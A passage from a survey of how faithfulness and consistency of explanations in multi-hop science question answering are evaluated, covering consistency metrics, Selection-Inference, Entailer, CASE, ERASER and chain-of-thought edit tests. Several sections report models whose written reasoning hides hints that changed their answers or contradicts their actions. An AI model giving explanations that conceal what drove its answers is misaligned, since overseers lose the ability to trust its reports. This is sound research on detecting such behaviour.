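Chance seems at least as likely. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* gives the size of the development set as only 496 questions. The average number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of questions, so scaling down the figures from Jansen and colleagues gives about five neighbours per question at K = 1 but only 1.5 at K = 3. These neighbours are also unevenly spread. Jansen and colleagues estimated that a collection would need at least 20,000 questions before 80% of them shared three facts with another question. The score at K = 3 therefore depends on a few topics with many near-identical questions, and choosing a different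 fact for one topic could move it by several points. The 2022 paper also lists a single random seed, so there is no measure of how much the score varies between training runs.

A copying error is also possible. The scores at K = 3 for ExplanationLP, Diff-Explainer and the answers-only solver are 29.04, 39.04 and 49.04, exactly ten points apart. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 49.04 score.

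### How a bad system can get a good score

A system that shows the same two facts for every question scores 100%, because every fact it shows for neighbouring questions also appears in its explanation for the question being scored. The formula doesn't penalise repeating facts where they don't belong. Diff-Explainer, for example, showed the same fact about precipitation for the question about sleet and the one about the atom, but this doesn't affect the score because the two questions are not neighbours.

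One remedy would be to measure the overlap between questions that share no gold facts and subtract it. The system with two fixed facts would then score 100 − 100 = 0. This would also match Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that similar decisions should have similar interpretations and dissimilar decisions dissimilar ones. Consistency@K tests only the first part of that principle.

A solver that repeats the same mistake also scores well on consistency. Suppose it explains every question about the seasons with the fact that the Earth's distance from the Sun changes during the year. This is true, but it doesn't cause the seasons. The solver's precision on these questions would be zero, but its consistency could be 100%.

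Choosing neighbours by their gold explanations causes further problems. WorldTree has two frequently used central facts about photosynthesis. One describes it as a conversion of carbon dioxide, water and solar energy, and the other as a source of food for the plant. If a system uses the first for one question and the second for its neighbour, the overlap is zero even though both explanations rest on the same science. Faithfully explaining a wrong answer can also lower the overlap. If the solver that chose "erosion prevention" shows the fact about erosion that it used, its explanation overlaps less with its explanation for a neighbouring question that it answered correctly using the fact about electricity.

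The most serious problem with using consistency to measure faithfulness is that the formula does not include the system's answers. Shuffling those answers at random would not change the consistency score. The retrieval program in the table has a score even though it answers no questions.

### What it adds to precision and the faithfulness score

Precision is calculated for each question separately. Suppose two questions about boiling both have p and q among their gold facts, and a system shows only p for the first and only q for the second. Its precision is 100%, but its consistency is zero. Either fact may be a reasonable choice, but the switch suggests that the system's choice depended on something other than the science, such as the wording of the questions.

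When precision is low and consistency is high, a developer should read the facts that keep recurring. They may be good facts that the annotators left out, or a repeated error, like the one about the seasons, that is easier to fix than scattered errors.

The jointly trained Diff-Comb Explainer scores 2.3 points higher than Diff-Explainer on faithfulness and 5.7 higher on precision@2, but 12.7 higher on consistency@2. Part of the consistency gain follows from the better precision, since systems that find more gold facts will also find more of those shared by similar questions. The rest may reflect the solving method. Diff-Explainer allows fractional choices, so two facts of nearly equal weight could easily swap places between similar questions.

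Higher precision doesn't guarantee higher consistency. ExplanationLP scores 10 points higher than retrieval alone on precision@2 but 1.5 points lower on consistency@2.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question gives a cleaner comparison, because the two versions mean the same thing and researchers can pair them without gold explanations. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes such a test on six sets of general questions. A language model reworded each question, and the system retrieved five documents for each version. The researchers then divided the number of documents two versions shared by the number of distinct documents retrieved for the pair. Two versions that shared three documents would score 3/7, or 43%. The averages ranged from 27% to 52%.

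The answers varied as well. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, a language model judged agreement between answers to differently worded versions of a question to be 48%. Agreement rose to 70% when every version came with the same documents. Wording therefore affected both which documents the system read and how it answered from the same documents. If such a system displayed its documents as an explanation, the explanation would change with the wording and would accurately reflect the change in what the system had read.

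The same work trained models to give similar outputs for reworded questions, without needing correct answers, and consistency improved. Applying that training to explanations would be risky because it rewards text for resembling other text. The explanations could become uniform while the process behind the answers stays as erratic as before.

Rewording a question can also change which option a model picks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that this happened on 15% to 30% of questions, averaged over the models tested, and that answers were less consistent on OpenBookQA than on most other question sets. When the answer changes, a faithful explanation should usually change too, so a fair test of explanation consistency counts only the pairs of original and reworded questions that get the same answer.

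A model's explanation can change when its input is reworded, even if its answer stays the same. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports a small drop in the similarity of explanations when small classifiers such as BERT judged paraphrased film reviews, including cases where the predicted label didn't change. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a large language model can also give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A study of rewording therefore needs to measure how much explanations vary when the question is unchanged.

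### Explanations that contradict one another

Two explanations can both be right even if they share no facts, as with the two accounts of soil erosion after trees are cleared. A contradiction is more serious because at least one of the two statements must be false. Solvers that select from a curated collection of facts rarely produce contradictions, but models that write free text can.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions automatically. Their target was a model that receives two sentences, writes an explanation of how they are related, and then labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The search had four steps:

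1. Take one of the model's explanations, such as "Snowboarding is done outside".
2. Write statements that conflict with it, by deleting a "not" or by rephrasing it to fit a different label.
3. Use a second model, trained to work backwards from explanations, to write a new input likely to produce the conflicting statement.
4. Give that input to the original model and check whether it writes exactly that statement.

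In the snowboarding case, the first sentence describes a man snowboarding in midair. The model correctly accepted that he "is outside in the snow". But when the second sentence said only that he "is outside", the model labelled the pair a contradiction and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. Human reviewers judged 82% of a sample of the new inputs realistic. Applying that rate leaves about 443 distinct pairs, or 4.5% of the starting examples. The true rate could be higher, since the search counted only exact matches. Camburu and colleagues found no contradictions when they looked by hand, so ordinary use of a model may reveal few even when a directed search can find hundreds.

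A later method, *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), questions the model directly. It extracts short statements from a question and the model's explanation, then turns them into yes-or-no questions with expected answers. For example, if a model explained "electricity production" by saying that heating air unevenly makes wind, a follow-up might ask whether uneven heating of air can cause wind. Answering "no" would contradict the explanation. In a small test with 20 starting questions about social bias, 45% of the best version's follow-ups met every quality criterion, compared with 38% of those a language model wrote unaided. The test did not measure how often models contradict themselves.

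### Whether faithful explanations must be consistent

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these tests assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly. If that is true, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful. A single clear failure would therefore count against the method, but proving it faithful would require checking a huge number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers rely on this assumption, but they leave its validity open.

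Contradictory explanations can both be faithful, because models may reason differently about similar questions. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about one picture. When asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes, because there is a dog. When asked whether there is a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. If the model detected the dog only when it processed the first question, both explanations are faithful, and the fault is in how it processes pictures. Explanations in their own experiment may also have been faithful despite contradicting each other, because the model they tested chose its label from the explanation alone. For example, it generated the false statement that snowboarding is not done outside, and that statement produced the wrong label.

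An integer-programming solver's explanations can also change when a word in the question is replaced with a synonym, because the weights that determine which facts it selects depend partly on shared words. The new explanation is still faithful if it lists the facts that contributed to the winning total. ExplanationLP's low consistency is therefore evidence of unstable reasoning, which its explanations may accurately reflect. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness only when the reasoning process stayed the same, which researchers can check for such a solver but usually not for a language model.

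Consistency is also not enough to show that explanations are faithful. If a solver reasons erratically, post-rationalized explanations that always cite the standard facts for a topic would be more consistent than faithful ones. Villa and colleagues likewise warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness.

Language models can also keep the same reasoning text while changing their answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. With statements about where the answer came from removed, the reasoning texts were still 96% as similar as those in pairs with matching answers. Claude, for example, gave the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer in both responses, but partly accepted a misleading claim in one and rejected it in the other. GPT-4o was the only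 model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. Some similarity is inevitable in two texts about the same question, but a reader who saw only the reasoning would have had little indication that the answers were opposite.

A more informative test is whether an explanation for one question helps predict the model's answer to a similar one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ran this test with other language models making the predictions, and found that access to the explanations corrected 11% to 36.5% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. A fixed explanation that fits every question would be little help in making these predictions, so the test avoids the worst weakness of consistency@K. But even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the errors uncorrected, and some were misleading. In one driving dilemma, a model explained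 its choice, then acted against that explanation when only the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

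## Systems built or trained to answer from their explanation

Consistent explanations can still be unrelated to how a system chose its answers. Engineers can instead build a system that has to use its explanation to reach an answer. Integer-programming solvers do this by adding up the weights of the facts they display. Language models need other methods, because a model that has the question can often answer it without using the facts or reasoning that accompany it. Some designs split the work between several models and withhold the question from some of them. Others train a single model so that its answer depends more on its own reasoning text.

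### Selection-Inference

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, describe a system called Selection-Inference. It consists of several language models with 7 billion parameters each, all trained separately. The input is a question, its answer options and a list of numbered facts, called the context. The system then works in rounds:

1. The selection model receives the question, the options and the context, and outputs the labels of the facts to combine, such as "sent 0" and "sent 3". A program replaces the labels with the text of the facts.
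2. The inference model receives only those facts, without the question, and writes a statement that should follow from them. The program adds this statement to the context.
3. A third model, the halter, receives the question and the new statement and outputs whether they are enough to give an answer. If not, another round begins.
4. If they are enough, the halter receives the statement and the options, without the question, and picks the option that matches the statement best.

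If the system reaches a set number of rounds without an answer, it returns "unknown".

One question asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. In the first round, the system combines two facts, that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways, and infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. In the second, it combines this inference with the fact that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and infers that more runways at an airport usually reduce congestion. The halter matches this conclusion to the option "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

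Creswell and Shanahan define a record of this process, called a trace, as a context C together with a sequence of reasoning steps ⟨s₀, i₀⟩, ⟨s₁, i₁⟩ and so on. In each step, s is the set of selected statements and i is the inference.

- A trace is *connected* if every statement in each selection sₖ either belongs to C or is the inference iⱼ of an earlier step (j < k).
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and each inference logically follows from its selection.

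Selecting facts by label makes a trace connected, apart from rare formatting errors, but nothing guarantees that the trace is valid. When the inference model received the correct facts for EntailmentBank steps, 64% of its statements matched the gold conclusion by the BLEURT threshold that Dalvi and colleagues use for trees. Some of the other statements may still have been sound.

Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror this definition of validity, which is stricter than the usual meaning of "faithful". The solver that chose "erosion prevention" by matching a word would be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense if its explanation accurately described the match, but its reasoning would not be valid.

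### The random-context test

Creswell and Shanahan turned EntailmentBank back into multiple-choice questions and compared Selection-Inference with two baselines. The first, Proof + Answer, is a single model that writes a whole proof and then the answer. The second is EntailmentWriter, the tree-building model of Dalvi and colleagues, with an answer added at the end. The context contains only the facts in the gold tree on the easier task, and also includes irrelevant facts on the harder one.

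| System | Accuracy, easier task | Accuracy, harder task | Accuracy, random context | Questions with invented facts, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 72.4% | 55.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 7.8% | 30.0% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 35.0% | 23.0% | 0% |

For the random-context test, Creswell and Shanahan used the easier task and replaced each question's facts with those of another question. A system that reasons from the facts it is given should then be unable to answer. They conclude that the baselines sometimes answer from knowledge stored in their weights, and that Selection-Inference mostly does not.

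The scores only weakly support this conclusion. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so one baseline did slightly better than guessing and the other slightly worse. Both had evidently got much of their accuracy from the correct facts. Selection-Inference scored far below guessing, but it alone could answer "unknown", which earns no credit. It would score 9.4% if it guessed on 38% of the questions and abstained on the rest. Abstaining is the right response to irrelevant facts, but the gap of 14 to 21 points then partly reflects which systems had to guess. Publishing the share of questions left unanswered, and the accuracy on the others, would show how much of the gap comes from abstaining.

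Creswell and Shanahan do give the abstention rate for a similar test on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic puzzles with true-or-false questions. They removed the facts and kept only the rules, so no valid trace was possible. Selection-Inference answered "unknown" in 69.7% of cases and scored 29.5%, while the baselines scored 61.2% and 53.4%. If both Selection-Inference figures cover the same questions, it answered 30.3% of them and was right almost every time, although guessing would have been right only half the time. In that case, information about the answers must have reached the system without valid reasoning. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that Proof + Answer looked for rules whose conclusion resembled the question. The selection model could have done the same, because it also receives the question.

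The results on invented facts are clearer. Proof + Answer made up facts on 60% of the harder questions, while Selection-Inference made up none. EntailmentWriter also made up none. It too refers to facts by label, so the labels explain the result, rather than the separation of selection from inference. Accuracy scores would not have shown the problem. With an added search that keeps the most promising partial traces, Selection-Inference answered 72.9% of the harder questions correctly. Another baseline, which wrote proofs freely but used the same halter and search, reached 76.2% while inventing facts on 40% of questions.

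### Entailer

Selection-Inference needs someone to supply the facts. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, describe a system that draws them from the model's own parametric knowledge and works backward from each answer option. It first turns the question and an option into a hypothesis, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity". A T5 model with 11 billion parameters then does three jobs:

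- It generates premises that might together entail the hypothesis, such as "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity".
- It gives each statement a direct score from 0 to 1 for whether the statement is true.
- It gives the step itself a score from 0 to 1 for whether the premises entail the hypothesis.

In the best version, the model generates six sets of premises for each hypothesis. The system discards any set in which a premise or the step scores below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest product of scores. It can then look for a proof of each premise in the same way, up to three levels deep. This search is called backward chaining. The proof score of a hypothesis H with premises P is

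proof(H) = step(P, H) × Π score(p), over all premises p in P

If the two premises about armor score 0.80 and 0.98 and the step scores 0.97, the proof score is 0.76. If the system then finds a proof for "A suit of armor is made of metal" that scores 0.90, it uses 0.90 for that premise instead of the direct score of 0.80, and the proof score of the hypothesis rises to 0.86. If it finds nothing better than 0.80, it keeps the direct score and stops there.

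A premise therefore takes the higher of its direct score and its proof score. The paper's main text describes this rule as general, but the full algorithm makes an exception for the hypothesis, which always takes its proof score. As a result, the system always chooses the option with the best proof. Without the exception, it could choose an option based on its direct score alone, and the displayed proof might have played no part. Tafjord and colleagues also tested a combined version that uses whichever score is more confident. In that version, the chosen option lacked the best proof on 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

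The model learned to reject bad proofs partly from flawed proofs that an early version of it had written. That version wrote proofs for the wrong options in EntailmentBank's training questions. One such proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowd workers then marked which premises were false and which steps did not follow.

Entailer was at least as accurate answering by proof as the same model was choosing answers by direct score. Both methods scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, answering by proof scored 75.4% and direct scoring 74.1%. Entailer was slow, however, taking about six minutes per question with proofs up to three levels deep.

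Tafjord and colleagues also found that on 51 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, the direct score picked the right option and the proof picked a wrong one. If that count comes from the version that scored 75.2%, the proof must have been right and the direct score wrong on another 51, since the two methods were equally accurate. In that case, the proofs changed the answer on at least a fifth of the questions, which is good evidence that they did not just justify the option with the best direct score.

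Six people at the researchers' institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier system that writes free text, for 100 correct answers. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises correct, and preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%. These ratings measure plausibility and logical support.

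The Entailer paper calls an explanation faithful if the answer follows logically from it, and truthful if it reflects what the model "believes", meaning that the model answers yes when asked whether each statement is true. Entailer is also somewhat faithful in the usual sense, because the scores in the displayed proof determine which answer option it selects.

But a proof score can still depend mainly on a direct score. Among the 51 failures, 20% were near-tautologies, in which one premise repeats the hypothesis in slightly different words. Entailer also produced a similar proof for a correct answer. It concluded that animals can hunt by cracking shells open. Its premises were that they can catch prey this way and that catching prey counts as hunting it. The second premise is trivial, so the proof score depends almost entirely on the direct score of the first, which rewords the original claim.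 The proof determined the answer here, but it contains little reasoning.

### Training a model to depend on its reasoning

Most current language models write a chain of thought and then an answer, with the question available throughout. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning by such a model, stated in terms of the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A.

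- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning is enough to determine the answer. The uncertainty that remains about A once C is known, written H(A | C), is low.
- *Completeness*: the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates this.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

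In the wind example, the two facts attached after the model had chosen "electricity production" are sufficient but not necessary.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tried to strengthen the path from reasoning to answer and block the one from question to answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four versions of the training questions:

- the original question with correct reasoning and the correct answer
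- the same question with altered reasoning that leads to a different answer
- the question with a misleading hint added, such as that an MIT professor believes a wrong option, but with the correct reasoning and answer
- no question, only the options with the correct reasoning and answer

In the last three versions, training adjusts only how the model predicts the answer, so the model learns to follow the reasoning it receives without learning to write false reasoning.

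The second part of CASE applies when the model is in use. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. CASE lets the model attend to the question while it writes its reasoning, but not while it writes its answer. The answer options remain visible because the model has to choose among them.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with four tests that alter the reasoning or the question and record whether the answer changes. Their faithfulness score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean of the four results. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's faithfulness score and accuracy.

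| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy, faithfulness | ARC-Easy, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, faithfulness | ARC-Challenge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 92.2% | 0.297 | 86.2% |
| Training only | 0.217 | 94.6% | 0.320 | 88.8% |
| Blocked attention only | 0.627 | 93.4% | 0.630 | 84.4% |
| Both (CASE) | 0.646 | 94.4% | 0.650 | 86.8% |

The other two models showed similar gains. Across the three models and four question sets, CASE's faithfulness score was on average 37% higher than the best competing method's, with about the same accuracy. The effect also carried over to other science questions. After training on ARC-Challenge, Llama's faithfulness score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.366 to 0.631, and its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 84.8%.

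Nearly all of the gain in faithfulness comes from blocking attention, and part of it follows from the design. One of the four tests replaces the reasoning with dots. A model that can't attend to the question then has little information besides the options, and guessing among four would change its answer 75% of the time. CASE's answers on ARC-Easy changed 64% of the time. The original Llama model's changed only 4% of the time, so it rarely needed written reasoning to reach its answer on these questions. CASE forces the model to answer from its reasoning, but the model may still have settled on an option before writing any.

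Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the block is incomplete. While the model writes its reasoning, information about the question enters the internal states it computes for those words, and the model can still use these states when it answers. They tried deleting the question before the answer, but this gave a faithfulness score of only 0.374 on ARC-Easy. In one component of that score, a test that changes the question and keeps the reasoning fixed, the answer changed in 20% of cases, although a deleted question should have no influence. With blocked attention, the figure was 0.2%. The paper doesn't explain the 20% figure, so it is hard to tell which design is better.

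An earlier method deletes the question during training as well. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had Llama 3.1 8B write a short chain of thought and then predict the answer from that text alone. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

R = ln p(correct answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(correct answer | reasoning₀)

where the second term comes from an untrained copy of the model that uses its own reasoning. The reward is high if the new reasoning makes the correct answer much more likely than the untrained copy's reasoning did.

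The accuracy of the model without the question rose from 36.1% to 79.9% on ARC-Challenge, while a matched model that kept the question reached 78.6%. The gain was large in good part because the starting accuracy was low, since an instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 86.2% before any training in the CASE experiments. Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy on ARC by 25 percentage points more for the model without the question than for the matched model, the largest such difference among the five question sets tested.

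The loss in accuracy varied by subject. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the model that did not see the question scored 55.5% and the matched model scored 68.7%. The difference averaged less than four points across all five sets.

Viteri and colleagues do not claim full faithfulness, noting that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning that happens to fit. They think this is unlikely in practice, partly because the reasoning is short and the training penalises text that the original model would be unlikely to write. These constraints matter most for problems the model can't solve immediately. A strong model may be able to answer a school science question immediately, and reasoning that simply states the answer also earns a high reward.

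Jia and colleagues changed the training procedure rather than the model's input. Their most successful method uses ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, but only the reasoning part of the text directly updates the model's weights. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as accurate as one trained normally.

When the researchers later added wrong hints, both models followed them about equally often. As normal training went on, the model's reasoning became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With the new method, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 90% of the cases where the model followed one, so the training made the hints' influence visible but did not remove it.

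Two other methods train models on altered reasoning steps. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) describes changing an operation in the reasoning, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, and training the model to change its answer in response. The tasks included HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and the method added 8.7% overhead to training. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step with a counterfactual statement and measures how far the log-probability of the answer drops. It then fine-tunes the model so that its answers depend more on such steps.

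### Training explanations to report what mattered

An explanation written after the answer can accurately describe what caused the answer, though it can't be the cause itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write accurate explanations of this kind. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model instead answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly".

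The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half the possible reward.

Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between how much part of the input influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they always go together. The tasks involved everyday reasoning and sentence pairs, not science exams. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints about what the user or a teacher believes, the reported correlations are 0.66 and 0.61, and the best result on unfamiliar question sets was 0.69.

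The figures for hints need confirmation because the paper reports the same numbers, to three decimal places, for a different experiment, possibly through a copying error. In that experiment, the models learned to give a yes-or-no prediction of whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models still failed to mention the influences when they wrote explanations, so detecting an influence and reporting it seem to be separate skills.

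Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the training reduced the models' accuracy. They also used the models' answers from before training to decide which insertions were influential. If training changed those answers, the reward may have favoured explanations that were accurate for the model before training but not after it. Llama's training on inserted words transferred only weakly to hints (a correlation of 0.18), and Qwen showed no such transfer. A model trained to disclose one kind of influence may therefore fail to disclose others, including those that nobody inserted, such as the association between "harnessed" and energy.

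### What construction can guarantee

Suppose Selection-Inference receives the question about heating air and three facts: heating air unevenly makes wind, wind is used for producing electricity, and wind causes erosion. The selection model picks the first two, the inference model concludes that heating air unevenly can be used for producing electricity, and the halter matches this to "electricity production". The trace is connected, and most people would accept the inference. Without the fact about electricity, the system would probably have given a different answer.

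But the choice of the second fact settled the answer, and the trace doesn't show why the selection model chose it. The model's input included the answer options, and it may have picked the fact about electricity because "harnessed" often occurs near words about energy. In that case, the explanation accurately shows how the answer followed from the selected facts but omits the shortcut used to select them. Hiding the options from the selection model would make such shortcuts harder, though the question alone can sometimes suggest an answer.

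In Entailer, a different part of the decision is hidden. The system tries to prove every answer option and chooses by comparing the proofs, so a user who sees only the winning proof can't tell how close the others came. A small difference in one premise's score can decide the result. The system can display all the proofs and scores, but it can't show why the model gave "A suit of armor is made of metal" a score of 0.95 rather than 0.85.

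CASE and Markovian training do not use separate components, and they leave more of the process hidden. Both make the answer depend on text, but a single model writes that text with full access to the question. The text can therefore convey a conclusion the model reached before writing it.

As with logic checks, visible steps help a user check one answer, but to rely on the system for other questions, the user also needs to know how it selects or generates its premises.

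An advantage of separate components is that researchers can test each one on its own. An inference model might generate "heating air unevenly can produce electricity" from memorized knowledge rather than from its two premises. ProofWriter largely rules this out because its puzzles contain made-up facts, such as that the rabbit is blue or the cow is rough. Given the right statements, the inference model drew the correct conclusion in at least 99.9% of the steps in these puzzles. Researchers could run a similar check in science by giving the model the false premise that wind is used for producing coal. If it still concluded that heating air can produce electricity, it would not be using its premises.

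## Changing the explanation to see whether the answer changes

Giving an inference model a false premise is a small example of an intervention test. Researchers change the explanation, run the system again and compare the answers. They can do this with almost any system, including ordinary language models not designed to answer from an explanation.

This test can fail a faithful explanation (a false alarm), usually because the answer stayed the same for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. It can also pass an unfaithful one (a miss), often because the edit itself disturbed the system and changed the answer.

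### Removing the selected facts

The simplest test deletes the facts that a system displays and measures how much less likely its answer becomes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores of this kind:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here m(x) is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer given the full input x. The selected text is r, and x \ r is the input without it. Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting text that mattered should make the answer less likely. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the selected text alone should support the answer about as well as the full input.

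Suppose two solvers both answer "electricity production" to the wind question and display the two facts about wind. Each has also retrieved a few irrelevant sentences. The question and options stay in place throughout. The probabilities in this table are made up.

| | Full input | Without the wind facts | With only the wind facts | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that uses the facts | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
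| Solver that links "harnessed" with energy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Comprehensiveness distinguishes the two solvers, but sufficiency scores are slightly better for the one that ignores its facts. That solver can answer from the question alone, so any facts would look sufficient. A good sufficiency score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its facts unless the model also does badly without them.

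Comprehensiveness can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful when the input contains the same information twice. If the first solver had also retrieved "Wind turbines generate electricity", it could still answer without the two displayed facts. The explanation's comprehensiveness score might then be close to zero, even though the solver had used those facts.

A model can answer wrongly because the shortened input is unlike the inputs it was trained on. A solver that always saw ten facts in training may become less confident when it sees eight, whichever two are missing. This is a real risk for DeYoung and colleagues, who reuse the trained model instead of retraining it on shortened inputs. They guard against it by also deleting words at random, which shows how much deletion by itself lowers the answer's probability.

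On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the researchers ranked the words of each question by importance, deleted the top-ranked words in amounts from 1% to 50% of the total, and averaged the drops in probability. Random rankings scored 0.07, and rankings by the model's attention weights scored hardly better, at 0.08. LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, scored 0.22. Some of LIME's lead is probably due to its similarity to the test, which also alters the input and measures the effect on the prediction.

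Attention nevertheless agreed better than LIME with the words human annotators marked, so it was more plausible but less faithful. The same happened on MultiRC, whose questions each depend on several sentences of a passage. ERASER includes none of the five science question sets described earlier, and the CoS-E model was right only 49% of the time. The two scores can still be computed for any solver that displays retrieved facts.

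### Editing the reasoning text

A chain of thought offers more to change than a list of facts, because the model wrote it and can continue it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four edits on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters:

- *Early answering*: cut the reasoning off after a certain number of sentences and ask for the answer.
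- *Inserted mistakes*: have another model rewrite one sentence so that it contains an error. The original model continues the reasoning from there and then answers.
- *Rewording*: have another model, which can't see the question, paraphrase the opening sentences. The original model again continues and answers.
- *Filler text*: replace the reasoning with a row of ellipses.

If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short (early answering) or a mistake is inserted, this suggests that the model did not need its reasoning. Rewording should preserve the meaning, so if accuracy falls, the model may have encoded useful information in its choice of words. Filler text tests whether the model benefits just from the extra computation that each added word provides.

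Suppose a model answers the wind question with this reasoning: "Heating air unevenly makes wind. Wind is used for producing electricity. So the answer is electricity production." An editor changes the second sentence to "Wind is used for preventing erosion." The model might continue "So the answer is erosion prevention", or it might write "But wind turbines also generate electricity" and keep its answer.

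*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores to measure how editing a model's reasoning affects its answer. Let z be the probability of the original answer given the original reasoning, and z′ its probability given the edited reasoning.

Δp = z − z′

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Φ = 1 if another option is now the most likely, and 0 otherwise

As a made-up example, suppose the probability of "electricity production" falls from 0.95 to 0.20 when the model accepts the mistake. Then Δp is 0.75, Δlog p is 1.56 (natural log), and Φ is 1. If the model rejects the mistake and the probability falls only to 0.93, Δp and Δlog p are both about 0.02 and Φ is 0.

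Lanham and colleagues used the simplest of these ideas and checked whether the answer changed. For early answering, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer after each cut and measured the area between that curve and 100%. They did the same for mistakes at different points in the reasoning. An area of 0 means the answer never changed. The table shows their three science sets, with the algebra set AQuA for contrast.

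| Question set | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |

The three science question sets scored lowest of the eight sets on both tests. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on each science set, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied more on its reasoning when it couldn't do the task without it.

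Part of the early-answering result on ARC-Easy follows from accuracy alone. A model that scores 96% both with and without reasoning must give the same, correct answer both times on at least 92% of the questions. Deleting all the reasoning could therefore have changed at most 8% of the answers, however closely the model followed it. Inserted mistakes have no such limit, because they can lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one, so the low scores in that column are more informative.

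Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raised a related objection. Lanham and colleagues had found that their 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one on seven of the eight sets, and took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. Bentham and colleagues repeated the measurement on three families of open models. They also corrected for weak models that keep choosing the same letter whatever the options say:

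normalised score = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) / (share of letters that match after shuffling the options)

The corrected score rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which raised doubts about whether it measures faithfulness at all. The correction itself may cause some of that relationship. An accurate model still picks the right option when its letter changes, which makes the denominator small and the score large.

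### What newer models do with altered reasoning

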